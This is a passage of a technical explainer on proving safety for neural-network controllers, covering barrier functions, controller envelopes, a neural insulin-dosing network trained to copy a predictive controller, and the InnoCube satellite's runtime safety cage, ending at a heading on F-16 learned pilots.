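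Such a proof also depends on the program that checks it. Yang and colleagues found a mistake in the code of an earlier method, which Wu and colleagues had applied to a flying vehicle with six state variables. The code was supposed to leave out only a tiny cube around the target, where all six variables are below 0.1 in magnitude, but it left out every state in which any one of them is below 0.1. The variables range from −1 to 1, so it left out about 47 per cent of the states in that range. After Wu and colleagues corrected the code, it could no longer train a controller that passed the check.

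### Barrier functions

A Lyapunov function proves convergence, which is more than safety requires. The counterpart for safety is a *barrier function* h, which is positive inside a safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The tutorial states the condition for continuous motion as

rate of change of h ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive constant. Well inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge it may not fall at all, so the state can't cross. For a loop that moves in steps, the corresponding condition is h(next state) ≥ (1 − α)·h(state), with α between 0 and 1.

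The earlier specification required x to stay between −2 and 2, so h = 4 − x² is a natural choice. When a = 1.5, the state stays wherever it starts, so h never changes and the condition holds, although no Lyapunov function exists because the state does not converge. When a = 1.6, the state moves from x = 1.9 to 2.09 and h falls from 0.39 to −0.37, so the condition fails.

A *control barrier function* requires only that, in each state, at least one available command satisfies the condition. It therefore separates the commands that keep the system safe from those that might not. An engineer can first prove that all the acceptable commands are safe and later train a network to choose among them.

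### A proof about every permitted command

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) observe in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* that, for continuous motion, researchers had verified learned barrier functions only with simple linear controllers. They start instead from control researchers' existing safety proofs. Such a proof concerns a *controller envelope*, which lists the commands that are safe in each state.

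The proofs use *differential dynamic logic*, a formal language for systems that combine a computer's decisions with motion described by differential equations. A typical statement has the form

start condition → [(controller; plant)*] no collision

The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that the last part is true after every possible run. The controller in this statement can be an envelope, which allows any permitted command. To prove the statement, an engineer finds an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start, rules out a collision, and remains true after one more cycle of controller and plant. The invariant is therefore true after any number of cycles.

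A braking car shows how this works. Suppose it is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared and accelerate at up to 2, and its computer decides every 0.5 seconds. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) gives the distance it needs before it may choose an acceleration a:

distance ≥ v²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)·(a·ε²/2 + ε·v)

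where v is the speed, b the braking and ε the time between decisions. For a = 2 this gives 40 + 1.4 × 10.25 = 54.35 metres. The same figure follows from the motion itself. If the car accelerates for half a second, it covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. Stopping from that speed takes another 44.1 metres.

| Distance to the obstacle at 20 m/s | Accelerations that the envelope permits |
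|---|---|
| 54.35 m or more | −5 to +2 m/s² |
| 52.15 m | −5 to +1 m/s² |
| 50 m | −5 to 0 m/s² |
| 40 m | Only −5 m/s² |

The invariant is that the car can still stop, which means its distance to the obstacle is at least v²/(2b). At this speed, no command can prevent a collision from less than 40 metres away, and the start condition excludes such states. A car that always stayed within the envelope would never hit the obstacle, however long the drive. Always braking would be safe too, but the envelope also lets a network learn to drive comfortably or economically.

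*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) presents a controller based on the same principle. The controller accepts a requested acceleration if there is enough distance for one full decision cycle, and otherwise brakes as hard as it can. Because the proof allows any request, it covers many designs for the software that makes the requests.

The model of the surroundings can undermine such a proof. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) examines the reasonable-looking assumption that an obstacle never appears closer than the car's braking distance. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second with an obstacle 45 metres away, and a faulty controller accelerates. Half a second later the car is travelling at 21 metres per second and is less than 35 metres from the obstacle, so it cannot stop in time.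 But if the model chooses a new obstacle position in each cycle, the assumption allows only positions at least 44.1 metres away. The model has in effect moved the obstacle back, so the proof succeeds for a controller that would crash the car.

### From the envelope to the network

VerSAILLE, a method from Teuber and colleagues, turns a proven envelope into a question about the network alone. In the braking example, the question would be whether the network outputs an acceleration that the envelope permits for every speed and distance from which the car can still stop. If so, the envelope's guarantee applies to the loop with the network in it, with no time limit.

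This is a network-level property, like the ten that Katz and colleagues checked with Reluplex, but a separate proof about the plant shows that this one is sufficient for safety. Verification therefore doesn't require tracking the network and the plant together through time, which avoids the error that grows from step to step in a reachable-set calculation.

The question is still hard for existing verification programs because they accept only linear conditions, and braking distance depends on the square of the speed. A second method, Mosaic, encloses each curved condition between straight pieces and divides the inputs into regions, so that an ordinary verifier can answer a linear question for each region.

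The straight pieces can cause false alarms. In the braking example, the car can still stop if the distance is at least v²/10. A straight line that touches this curve at 10 metres per second gives a minimum distance of only 30 metres at 20 metres per second, where the true minimum is 40. The verifier might therefore flag the network's command at 35 metres, although the envelope does not cover that state. Mosaic checks each flagged case against the original curved condition. Within a small enough region, a ReLU network is a single linear formula, so this exact check involves only a few variables and is manageable. Mosaic reports a violation only if a real one exists, and given enough time it always reaches an answer.

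Teuber and colleagues tried this on a cruise controller with 256 ReLU neurons. About 3 per cent of its inputs led to unsafe commands, and some of these caused crashes in simulation. They retrained the network twice, starting about 13 per cent of the practice runs in the unsafe regions. Afterwards the network was safe everywhere except at very small distances, where an emergency brake can take over. The final check took about two minutes and covers a trip of any length.

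They also ran four reachability programs from the 2022 edition of the contest on this controller. Only one proved anything, and it proved safety for just 0.1 seconds from 0.009 per cent of the states. This is a fair illustration of the gap, though these programs solve a different problem and do not need an envelope. The example is also less realistic than it sounds, because its car can brake and accelerate at 100 units, about ten times gravity if the units are metres per second squared.

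In another test, the controller steered an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew 30,000 steps without a crash, and Teuber and colleagues expected it to be at least almost safe. But the analysis found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space and confirmed real violations in 72 regions. The gusts in training were drawn uniformly at random, and dangerous sequences were so rare that none occurred during the test flight.

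### Two safe networks out of eight

The main test was a set of networks for vertical collision avoidance. They belong to the same family as the ACAS Xu networks but advise the pilot to climb or descend. Here too, the previous advisory determines which network is used. Each network has six hidden layers of 45 neurons. A near collision is defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

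Jeannin and colleagues had proved an envelope for this problem. Teuber and colleagues used it to check eight networks against an intruder in level flight. The checks covered height differences of up to 8,000 feet, ownship vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second, and 6 to 40 seconds until the near collision.

| Previous advisory | Result | Hours for the full analysis | Regions with unsafe advice |
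|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | 0 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
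| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

In one failure, the ownship has an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The network then advises a descent at the same rate, and a near collision follows six seconds later. The near collision was avoidable, because the analysis considers only states from which the envelope still allows a safe advisory.

The proof for "do not climb" needed Mosaic's exact check because the straight-line approximation alone produced false alarms. The two safe results don't guarantee that the complete system is safe, because it switches to another network for the next decision whenever the advisory changes, and six of the eight networks can give unsafe advice. A less exhaustive search also found near collisions after "do not climb" and "do not descend" when the intruder was climbing or descending.

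Two further assumptions weaken the result. Teuber and colleagues, like Jeannin and colleagues, ignored the "clear of conflict" output, so a network that wrongly gives it instead of a warning would still pass. They also assumed that the pilot obeys, with a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of g.

The networks, with 270 ReLU neurons each, were the largest the method had handled. That size is enough for many controllers that replace a table or a simple control law, but far too small for one that processes images.

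### When the arithmetic is not exact

All these envelope proofs use exact real numbers. In practice, sensors have limited accuracy, small processors round their results, and motors and brakes do not deliver exactly what the computer commands. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, show that even a tiny error of this kind can invalidate a proof.

The simplest example is a robot that drives towards a wall and cannot reverse. At a distance p from the wall, it may choose any speed v that will not bring it to the wall before its next decision, T seconds later. With exact arithmetic, this is safe for ever. But if the actual speed can be 0.01 metres per second higher than the command, the robot may creep forward a centimetre every second even when the computer commands a stop. If it stops one metre from the wall, it can hit the wall after 100 seconds. Stopping earlier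 only delays the collision, and a proof that covered one minute would not reveal the problem.

The solution is to let the robot reverse, and to permit a speed v only if

p − T·(v + δ) ≥ 0

where δ is the largest possible error. At the wall, the robot must then command a retreat at speed δ or more.

The cruise-control envelope had a similar fault, because at the edge of the safe region it relied on exact full braking. In the braking example, a car at 20 metres per second and 40 metres from the obstacle must brake at 5 metres per second squared. If the brakes deliver only 4.9, the car needs 40.8 metres to stop and hits the obstacle. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert revised the envelope so that it no longer depends on perfect braking, and proved the new version safe.

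To find such faults systematically, they describe control as a game between two players. Demon tries to keep the system safe and chooses the command. Angel chooses the errors, within fixed limits, and everything in the surroundings that the controller cannot set. An envelope is *robust* if Demon can always choose a permitted command that keeps the system safe, whatever Angel does. If the envelope is not robust, no network can pass the check, so retraining would not help.

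If the envelope is robust, the researchers check that the network's resulting command lies within it for every state in the invariant and every error within the limits. A program called Daisy then writes the controller in *fixed-point arithmetic*, which stores each number with a set number of binary digits, and guarantees that the rounding error never exceeds the proven limit.

For a simple robot controller that may reverse, they proved safety with errors of up to 0.25 in both the measured distance and the speed. An ordinary 32-bit version has a rounding error of about 0.000005, far less than the proof allows. Daisy produced a version that uses at most 17 bits, runs in 30 processor cycles instead of 68, and is still safe.

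| Controller | Check with exact arithmetic | Check with errors | Time to generate the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 2.0 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| Cruise control, three possible commands | 59 seconds | 1 minute | 2.0 hours |
| Collision avoider after "do not climb" | 18.9 minutes | 27.5 minutes | 1.7 hours |
| Collision avoider after "do not descend" | 15.8 minutes | 19.1 minutes | 1.8 hours |

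The larger controllers gained little speed because they needed almost as many bits as the ordinary versions, but the proof now covers the program that would run on the chip.

When a controller chooses among a few commands and two have almost equal scores, even a tiny rounding error can change the choice from braking to accelerating. More precision cannot remove these borderline states, so the check shows that wherever an error within the limit could change the choice, every command that might result is safe.

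The cruise-control and aircraft proofs include errors in the network's output from rounding or the actuator, but only the robot example also includes sensor error. The error in a distance reading can be much larger than a rounding error, and an engineer has to find its limit by measurement before any of these proofs can use that limit.

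## Insulin delivery: a network trained to copy an existing controller

A model of a car or a quadrotor can be fairly accurate, but the human body is much harder to model because the same dose of insulin affects people differently, and its effect on one person changes from day to day. Researchers at the University of Virginia offer another kind of evidence for their neural insulin controller, which is that the network closely copies a controller that already works.

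### A loop that cannot take insulin back

In type 1 diabetes, the body destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin delivery system takes over their function with a feedback loop. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, an algorithm calculates an insulin dose, and a pump delivers it under the skin. Virginia's system repeats this every five minutes. The patient's body is the plant, and meals and exercise are disturbances.

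The loop has long delays. Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, explain that the sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, where changes appear later than in the blood. Rapid-acting insulin starts to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours. By the time a dose peaks, the algorithm has chosen another 12 to 24 doses.

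A controller can make up for too small a dose by giving more insulin later, but after too large a dose it can stop the pump but cannot remove the insulin already in the body. De Farias and Bessa (2022), in *Intelligent Control with Artificial Neural Networks for Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, name this one-way effect as an obstacle to safe control. After too large a dose, glucose may fall far enough to cause a seizure or loss of consciousness unless the patient eats carbohydrate in time. Trials therefore report the share of time glucose spends below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), as well as the share in the target range of 70 to 180.

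### The original controller and its copy

*Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (Castillo, Pryor and colleagues, 2025) describes the original controller, which is a model predictive controller. It uses recent glucose readings and doses to estimate how much insulin is still under the skin and in the blood. It then predicts glucose with a linear model and plans doses that minimise a penalty, which rises with the distance from a target of 120 mg/dL, the size of the doses, and any predicted fall below 70 mg/dL. When a lot of insulin is still active, the controller gives less weight to high glucose, so it doses strongly at the start of a meal and holds back later.

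The controller has hard limits on doses, but it enforces the lower limit on glucose only through a penalty. It can therefore choose doses that it predicts will take glucose below 70 if every alternative has a higher total penalty.

Solving this problem may take at least 110 kilobytes of working memory, which is a lot for a pump or a patch worn on the skin. Castillo and colleagues' network stores its weights in 41 kilobytes and needs about 1 kilobyte of working memory.

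The training data came from running the original controller on 100 virtual patients in a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Meals, exercise, insulin sensitivity and other conditions varied over 4.5 million simulated days, which gave about 1.3 billion pairs of state and dose. Most of these pairs were nearly identical, because patients spend most of their time in a few common states. A network trained on the raw data would be less accurate in rare states, which are often the dangerous ones.

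Castillo and colleagues therefore filtered the data. For each new pair, a program finds the most similar pair that it has already kept and calculates

difference = (distance between the states)² + S·(difference in dose)²

The program keeps the new pair only if the result exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, S is 0.01, and two states contribute 0.2 to the sum. If their doses differ by 2, the total is 0.24 and the program discards the new pair. If the doses differ by 10, the total is 1.2 and the program keeps it. The final dataset is therefore densest where a small change in the patient's state changes the dose a lot.

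With a threshold of 1, adding the dose term cut the largest dose difference between a discarded pair and its nearest kept neighbour from 303 to 6.5 in the controller's units. The dataset grew only from 11.7 to 21.8 million pairs. The network was about four times as accurate when trained on the filtered data as when trained on the raw data.

Castillo and colleagues also used the filter to check whether they had run enough simulations. In the last 50, it rejected 98 per cent of pairs at the coarsest threshold, and they conclude that the data contain almost all the necessary information. At the finest threshold it rejected only 76 per cent, so about a quarter of the pairs were still new. The check covers only states that the simulator can produce.

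### Two small trials

Two networks trained with this method received FDA clearance for trials in people. Kovatchev and colleagues ran the first trial, of a network they call the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas. Fifteen adults spent 20 hours in a hotel with the network in control and 20 hours with the original controller, in random order. Veeva's copy of the registry record, *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas*, lists the trial as open-label, so the participants knew which controller they were using.

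Pryor and colleagues then tested a smaller network in AIDANET, a system that can work without users reporting their meals. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) compares seven days on AIDANET at home with seven days of usual care in six adults.

| | Network, first trial | Original, first trial | AIDANET, pilot | Usual care, pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
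| Participants | 15 | The same 15 | 6 | The same 6 |
| Time on each | 20 hours | 20 hours | 7 days | 7 days |
| Mean glucose, mg/dL | 130.0 | 132.3 | 161.3 | 168.0 |
| Time between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 86.1% | 87.5% | 66.4% | 63.3% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 0.9% |

The 87.5 per cent comes from Al-Dhaleai and colleagues. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) gives 87.25 per cent. Either way, the two algorithms performed almost equally well, and the time with glucose below 70 mg/dL differed by about a minute per session. But the trial was too small to establish formally that the network is no worse.

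The network took 1.4 milliseconds to compute each dose and the original controller took 8.3, about six times as long. Castillo and colleagues had measured a 180-fold difference, so the speedup probably depends heavily on the hardware and the solver. Even 8.3 milliseconds is negligible in a five-minute cycle, so the practical gain is that the algorithm could run inside the pump, where memory and battery power are scarce.

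The AIDANET pilot is weaker evidence about the copy because it did not compare the network with the original algorithm in patients. Participants spent more time with glucose below 70 than they did in usual care, though with six people the difference could easily be chance. The closest test of the copy was a retrospective comparison of doses, which Rodrigues and colleagues summarise. For 99 per cent of the small automatic doses, the network differed from the original by less than 0.0317 units of insulin. When glucose was below 70, it did not differ. The network needed 11 kilobytes of storage, against about 3,500 for the earlier version.

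### What a close copy inherits

If the original controller is safe and the network gives almost the same doses, the evidence for the original should also apply to the network. This is a good argument for average results, and the first trial supports it. When both algorithms ran on the same inputs, their doses differed by an average of 0.031 units per hour. Even if every difference had been in the same direction, the total over 20 hours would have been only 0.62 units.

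Only evidence about the original controller can carry over to the copy. University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024) describes the original in the trial as an advanced experimental system, separate from Control-IQ, a commercial system that Virginia's researchers also developed. The FDA has approved Control-IQ for people aged two and over, but its much larger record can't be used as evidence for the network, because the network was trained to copy a different system.

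The 99 per cent figure also leaves out the doses that matter most. At one dose every five minutes, the other 1 per cent is about 20 doses per person per week, and the figure puts no limit on how large those errors are. Exact agreement below 70 is reassuring, but both algorithms probably command little or no insulin there. The overdose that causes a low is usually delivered an hour or two earlier, while glucose is still normal or high.

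A copy can also keep the original controller's formal guarantee, as in Alsmeier and colleagues' chemical reactor, if the original tolerates the copy's largest error. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) requires a limit on that error in every state of the operating range. Virginia's researchers have measured the error in a very large sample of states but have not proved a limit for all of them. Their original controller also penalizes low glucose without guaranteeing that it won't occur, so a copy would not have that guarantee either.

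### How small errors can compound

Another weakness of measuring the network's error on the original controller's data is that the network's own doses change which states come next. Suppose the network gives slightly too much insulin at each step after a meal. After an hour, the patient has more active insulin than the original controller would ever have allowed at that glucose level. The training data may contain no such state, so the network's next dose could be even further off.

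Ross and Bagnell gave this effect a bound in 2010. Let H be the number of steps, let each step cost at most 1, and let ε be the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the original in a state that the original visits. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives a short informal derivation. The first error happens at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). In the worst case the copy is lost from then on and pays the full cost for the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Adding this up over all t gives

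expected extra cost ≤ min(H, ε·H²)

If ε is 1 in 10,000, the bound is about 6 for a 20-hour session of 240 doses and about 406 for a week of 2,016 doses. The week has 8.4 times as many doses, but its bound is 71 times as large. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) notes that Ross and Bagnell also showed that this quadratic growth cannot be improved for plain copying, in which the network learns only from the original controller's own runs.

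Castillo and colleagues describe this kind of training, in which the original algorithm controlled every simulated patient. But they included simulated days when patients gave themselves extra insulin before meals, which probably added some states that the algorithm would not have reached on its own.

A method called DAgger addresses the problem by letting the copy control the plant, recording what the original would have done in each state that results, and adding these state-action pairs to the training data. This would be easy for insulin, because the original is a program that can calculate the right dose for any state. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) reports that DAgger replaces H² in the bound with μ·H, where μ is roughly the most harm one wrong action can do if the original takes over straight afterwards. μ is small for a car that drifts slightly in its lane, but large for a large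 insulin overdose, because the original could not remove the insulin.

The quadratic bound is very pessimistic for small errors, though. It assumes that every step after a single mistake also goes wrong, while a stable loop corrects small errors, as the single-state loop with a = 1.2 did. Glucose control may well behave similarly, since a slightly large dose lowers the next readings and the network then gives less. The first trial is consistent with this, but nobody has proved it for the real plant, and this self-correction would not help after one very large dose.

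### What trials of this size show about rare events

Neither trial had a serious adverse event. If these events happen independently at a rate of r per day, the chance of none in n days is e^(−r·n), which falls to 5 per cent when r·n is about 3. A trial of n days without any events therefore rules out only rates above about 3/n per day, with 95 per cent confidence.

| | Person-days on the network | Highest rate compatible with no events |
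|---|---|---|
| First trial | 12.5 | 88 per person per year |
| AIDANET pilot, at home | 42 | 26 per person per year |
| Both together | 54.5 | 20 per person per year |

The two trials together could not rule out a rate of twenty episodes of severe low blood sugar a year, which would be intolerable. They are much better at detecting common faults. The network chose about 3,600 doses in the first trial, so a tendency to overdose after ordinary meals would probably have shown up.

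The choice of participants also limits the evidence. The pilot excluded anyone who had had a seizure or lost consciousness from low glucose in the previous year, according to its registry record as reproduced by Syfrah (2024). Each participant also needed a companion who knew the emergency procedures and lived with them or within about 30 minutes. These precautions are sensible, but people at higher risk would eventually use such a device too, often alone.

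In a larger planned trial, listed by ClinicalTrialsFind, 50 people would each use a version called AIDANET AI for four weeks. If no severe events occurred in those 1,400 person-days, the trial would rule out rates above about one event per person every 15 months. Ruling out lower rates would take far more testing.

Copying an existing controller also provides no evidence for features that the original lacks. The University of Virginia, for example, used reinforcement learning to train a module that doses for meals without any input from the user. This module has no original to match, so the evidence for it has to come from simulation and its own trials.

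### A stability proof with no patients

De Farias and Bessa take nearly the opposite approach, using a network with eleven hidden neurons whose weights change during operation. They use a Lyapunov function to prove that the weights stay bounded and that the glucose error eventually stays within ε/λ of zero, where ε is the network's largest remaining approximation error and λ is a gain the designer chooses.

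The proof assumes that glucose responds to insulin immediately and treats everything else as a disturbance that the network can learn from the glucose error alone. But the virtual patients in the paper's own simulations have four state variables, including insulin under the skin and in the blood. Two patients with the same glucose level but different amounts of active insulin need different doses, and this network cannot distinguish between them. So there is no reason to expect ε to be small. With the published settings, insulin raises glucose in the assumed model, and the network has to correct for this. The proof also covers only where glucose ends up, so it does not rule out a dangerous low on the way there.

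In simulation the controller kept glucose in range more than 95 per cent of the time, for 20 virtual patients over a week and for one over 63 days. This is higher than the 86 per cent in the Virginia trial, but the virtual patients were much more alike than real ones. Their parameters typically differed by about 5 per cent from patient to patient and by up to 10 per cent over the day. The controller was not tested on real patients in this work, so the results from the 15 adults in the hotel are better evidence than the proof for deciding whether to let it dose people.

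A proof that directly rules out overdosing would be more useful. *Vancomycert* (2026) presents one for a neural network that doses an antibiotic. It verifies a property of the network which implies that automated dosing never raises the drug above its safe concentration, however long treatment lasts. This proof, too, is about a simplified model of the patient, and the network learned from synthetic data.

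## A satellite and a fighter jet: learned controllers run behind fixed limits

Unlike the insulin network, a network trained by reinforcement learning usually has no original controller whose evidence can be reused, and researchers have produced proofs only for small networks and fairly simple plants. Engineers can instead surround the network with ordinary software that restricts its commands and switches it off when the machine gets too close to a limit. The safety argument then concerns the plant and that software. Test teams have flown learned controllers this way on a German satellite and an American fighter jet.

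### A network that turns a satellite

Two German universities built InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram research satellite that reached orbit in January 2025. It turns with three *reaction wheels*, one for each axis. When a motor spins a wheel one way, the satellite turns the other way.

On 30 October 2025 a neural network controlled such a turn. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. An earlier project had prepared one for the European satellite OPS-SAT, but ran the full AI control loop only in simulation and on the ground. One motive for the 2025 test was to avoid manual tuning, which can take months or years for a conventional controller, according to the University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025).

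The network reads 39 numbers once a second. They include the current and previous values of the satellite's attitude error, rotation rates, wheel speeds and local magnetic field, as well as the last command. The network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons each and outputs a torque for each wheel. One evaluation takes about 38 milliseconds on the satellite's small processor.

The reward in training depended mainly on the angle between the satellite's attitude and the target. In the first version, a satellite turning toward the target earned at most 1 point per second. It earned about 0.12 at 90 degrees away and 0.97 at 10 degrees. If it turned away, it lost between 1 and 2 points. Within 1 degree of the target, the reward jumped to as much as 11 points for a satellite that had stopped turning. Smaller deductions discouraged fast rotation throughout.

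The team trained the network entirely in simulation and varied the simulated satellite from run to run. Its resistance to turning, or *moment of inertia*, differed by up to 15 per cent on each axis. The team took the sensor noise from measurements in a cooled vacuum chamber and increased it by a fifth. For the final version, which trained for another billion simulated seconds, the satellite also started with a random rotation of up to 5 degrees per second on each axis.

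### Thirteen turns in orbit

The first turn began about 149 degrees from the target. After 114 seconds the error was below 1 degree on every axis, and it stayed there for the remaining four and a half minutes of the recording. This turn used the earlier version of the network, and the satellite's software limited the wheels to much lower speeds and torques than the network had trained with.

In December the team compared the final version with the satellite's own proportional-derivative controller. A turn counted as successful if the error on all three axes stayed below 1 degree for at least 15 seconds.

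| | Neural controller | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|
| Seven turns, six of them identical | 7 succeeded, in 44 to 96 seconds | 3 succeeded, in 66 to 74 seconds |
| Six different turns | 6 succeeded, in 52 to 124 seconds | 2 succeeded, in 78 and 134 seconds |
| Error limit at which every turn succeeds | 1° | 1.8° in the first set, 2.0° in the second |

This is good evidence that the network works in orbit, but weak evidence that it outperforms conventional control. The satellite's most demanding task needs an accuracy of only 17 degrees, so its engineers had no reason to tune the conventional controller further. That controller also gave smoother commands. Djebko and colleagues present its results as a reference and do not claim that the comparison is fair.

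The errors are also relative to the satellite's own estimate of its attitude. InnoCube has no star tracker, and in these tests the software estimated the attitude by adding up gyroscope readings. If a gyroscope reads 0.02 degrees per second too high, which is about the typical error on one axis in the training noise, the estimate drifts by more than 2 degrees in 114 seconds. The satellite would then point off target by about that much even if the measured error were small. This doesn't affect the comparison much, because both controllers relied on the same gyroscopes.

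### Wheels that started late

The real wheels behaved in ways the simulator did not model. Each wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after the software switched it on, and the delay differed from wheel to wheel. At low speeds, the measured wheel speed sometimes jumped by more than 150 revolutions per minute (rpm) although the satellite's motion showed no change. In one run on 8 December, the x-axis wheel twice failed to respond for several seconds, and the satellite took 132 seconds to settle.

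The team chose not to add these faults to the simulator and retrain the network, because they wanted to see whether it could handle conditions it had not been trained on. It could, but the turns took longer than in simulation, where the seven in the first set took 14 to 38 seconds. The accuracy after settling was about the same.

Varied training probably helped, but the experiment can't show how much because the team flew no network trained without it. The faults were also fairly mild. A satellite whose wheel does nothing for 20 seconds only reaches its target late, so we can infer little from the result about machines that can't tolerate such a delay.

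### The Safety Cage

Before the flights, the team listed the ways the experiment could endanger the satellite and ranked them by severity. The main danger was rotation faster than about 20 degrees per second, which could strain the flexible antennas, weaken radio contact and make the solar panels less effective. A faulty controller could cause such rotation by spinning up the wheels or by giving wrong commands to the *magnetorquers*, electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field.

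The resulting *Safety Cage* has two parts. The first is a set of hard limits. Whatever the network outputs, the software clips the change in wheel speed to 100 rpm per second. It also clips wheel speed to 1,500 rpm on the x and y axes and 700 rpm on the z axis. An experiment can last at most 15 minutes.

The second part is a runtime monitor, a separate module that runs alongside the control loop and compares the satellite's measurements with limits set by the operators. If the satellite turns faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis, the monitor disables the controller and the satellite enters an idle state in which the wheels receive no commands. After a while the software also cuts power to the wheels. Only an operator on the ground can restart the experiment.

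The monitor's limit on rotation rate also affected the training. The earlier network had learned without any such limit, so a long turn might have triggered a shutdown. The final version lost points during training for any rotation faster than 10 degrees per second, which left a margin below the monitor's limit.

### What the wheel limits guarantee

The hard limits prove something about the satellite whatever the network does. If the satellite and its wheels all start at rest, their total angular momentum is zero, and it stays zero unless something outside pushes on them. On each axis, therefore,

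satellite's rate = wheel speed × (wheel's inertia / satellite's inertia)

in the opposite direction. The wheel's moment of inertia is 0.0000568 kg·m², and 1 rpm is 6 degrees per second. On the x axis, a wheel at 1,500 rpm turns at 9,000 degrees per second, which gives 9,000 × 0.0000568 / 0.0428 = 11.9 degrees per second for the satellite.

| Axis | Satellite's inertia (kg·m²) | Wheel limit | Fastest rotation from rest |
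|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.0428 | 1,500 rpm | 11.9°/s |
| y | 0.0422 | 1,500 rpm | 12.1°/s |
| z | 0.00985 | 700 rpm | 24.2°/s |
| z, with the limit used on the first flight | 0.00985 | 500 rpm | 17.3°/s |

Starting from rest, the satellite cannot exceed 20 degrees per second about its x or y axis, whatever commands the wheels receive. This argument depends only on the plant and the limits, so it holds for any network, regardless of size or training. It fails for the z axis because the satellite is long and thin and turns easily about that axis, so the monitor is still needed. A wheel speed limit of about 575 rpm would have made the argument work for the z axis too, and the first flight's limit of 500 rpm was low enough.

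How fast the satellite can spin also depends on its initial rotation. One turn in December began with the satellite already rotating at about 6 degrees per second around its z axis, and the z wheel could in principle have pushed that to about 30 degrees per second. Outside forces also slowly add momentum, mainly because InnoCube is slightly magnetic, more so than its builders expected.

The monitor switches off the wheels at 20 degrees per second, but the satellite can still end up turning faster than that. At the permitted torque, the z wheel can raise the rate by about 3.5 degrees per second every second, so if the monitor checks once a second, like the rest of the control software, the shutdown could come at 23. The team's failure analysis also includes a risk from the shutdown itself. If outside forces have spun up the z wheel to 700 rpm while the satellite pointed steadily, the wheel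 transfers that momentum to the satellite as it slows down, leaving the satellite turning at 24 degrees per second.

The monitor never had to act in any of the experiments. This reflects well on the network, but it also means that the flights did not test the shutdown.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

Control engineers call this arrangement the *Simplex architecture*. A complex controller that nobody has proved safe runs the machine in normal operation. A monitor checks the machine's state, and a simple backup controller, which engineers can analyse thoroughly, takes over when the monitor triggers it. In aviation the usual name is *runtime assurance*. NASA's F-15 similarly separated its learning software from its safety monitors.

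The scheme is sound only if the monitor switches while the backup can still recover. Take the plant x' = 1.2x + u again, with commands limited to between −0.5 and 0.5, and suppose that states above 3 are forbidden. The backup always applies the lowest command, u = −0.5. From x = 2.6 the next state is 2.62, then about 2.64, and nine steps after the switch the state passes 3. The backup can bring the state down only from below 2.5, and at exactly 2.5 it can just hold the state where it is. A monitor that waits until x reaches 2.9 would therefore switch too late to prevent a violation, even though 2.9 is still an allowed state.

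The monitor has to switch even earlier if the learned controller can do harm between two checks. In the worst case, the network commands +0.5, which takes x from 1.67 to 2.5 in a single step. A monitor that checks only the state must therefore take over above 1.67. One that also checks each command before it takes effect can intervene less. At x = 2, it could allow any command up to 0.1, because the next state would be at most 2.5. The controller envelope for the braking car required enough distance for one more decision cycle for the same reason.

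The monitor may take over when the learned controller would have managed without it, and the more cautious the monitor is, the less the network can do. The monitor also depends on its sensors. On InnoCube, a false jump of 150 rpm in a wheel's measured speed could trigger a needless shutdown, and a reading that is too low could hide a real problem.

InnoCube's backup is to do nothing. This is safe because a tumbling satellite has nothing nearby to hit, and the solar panels on all its long sides collect more energy than it uses even while it tumbles. The operators can take hours to work out what went wrong. An aircraft that stops receiving commands keeps moving fast and may be turning, diving or heading for another aircraft, so its backup has to fly it.

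Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give the radius of a level turn as V²/(g·tan φ), where V is the speed, g the acceleration of gravity and φ the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. An aircraft flying straight towards the edge of its permitted airspace must begin its turn at least that far away, and each second of delay brings it another 200 metres closer to the edge.

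### Learned pilots in an F-16

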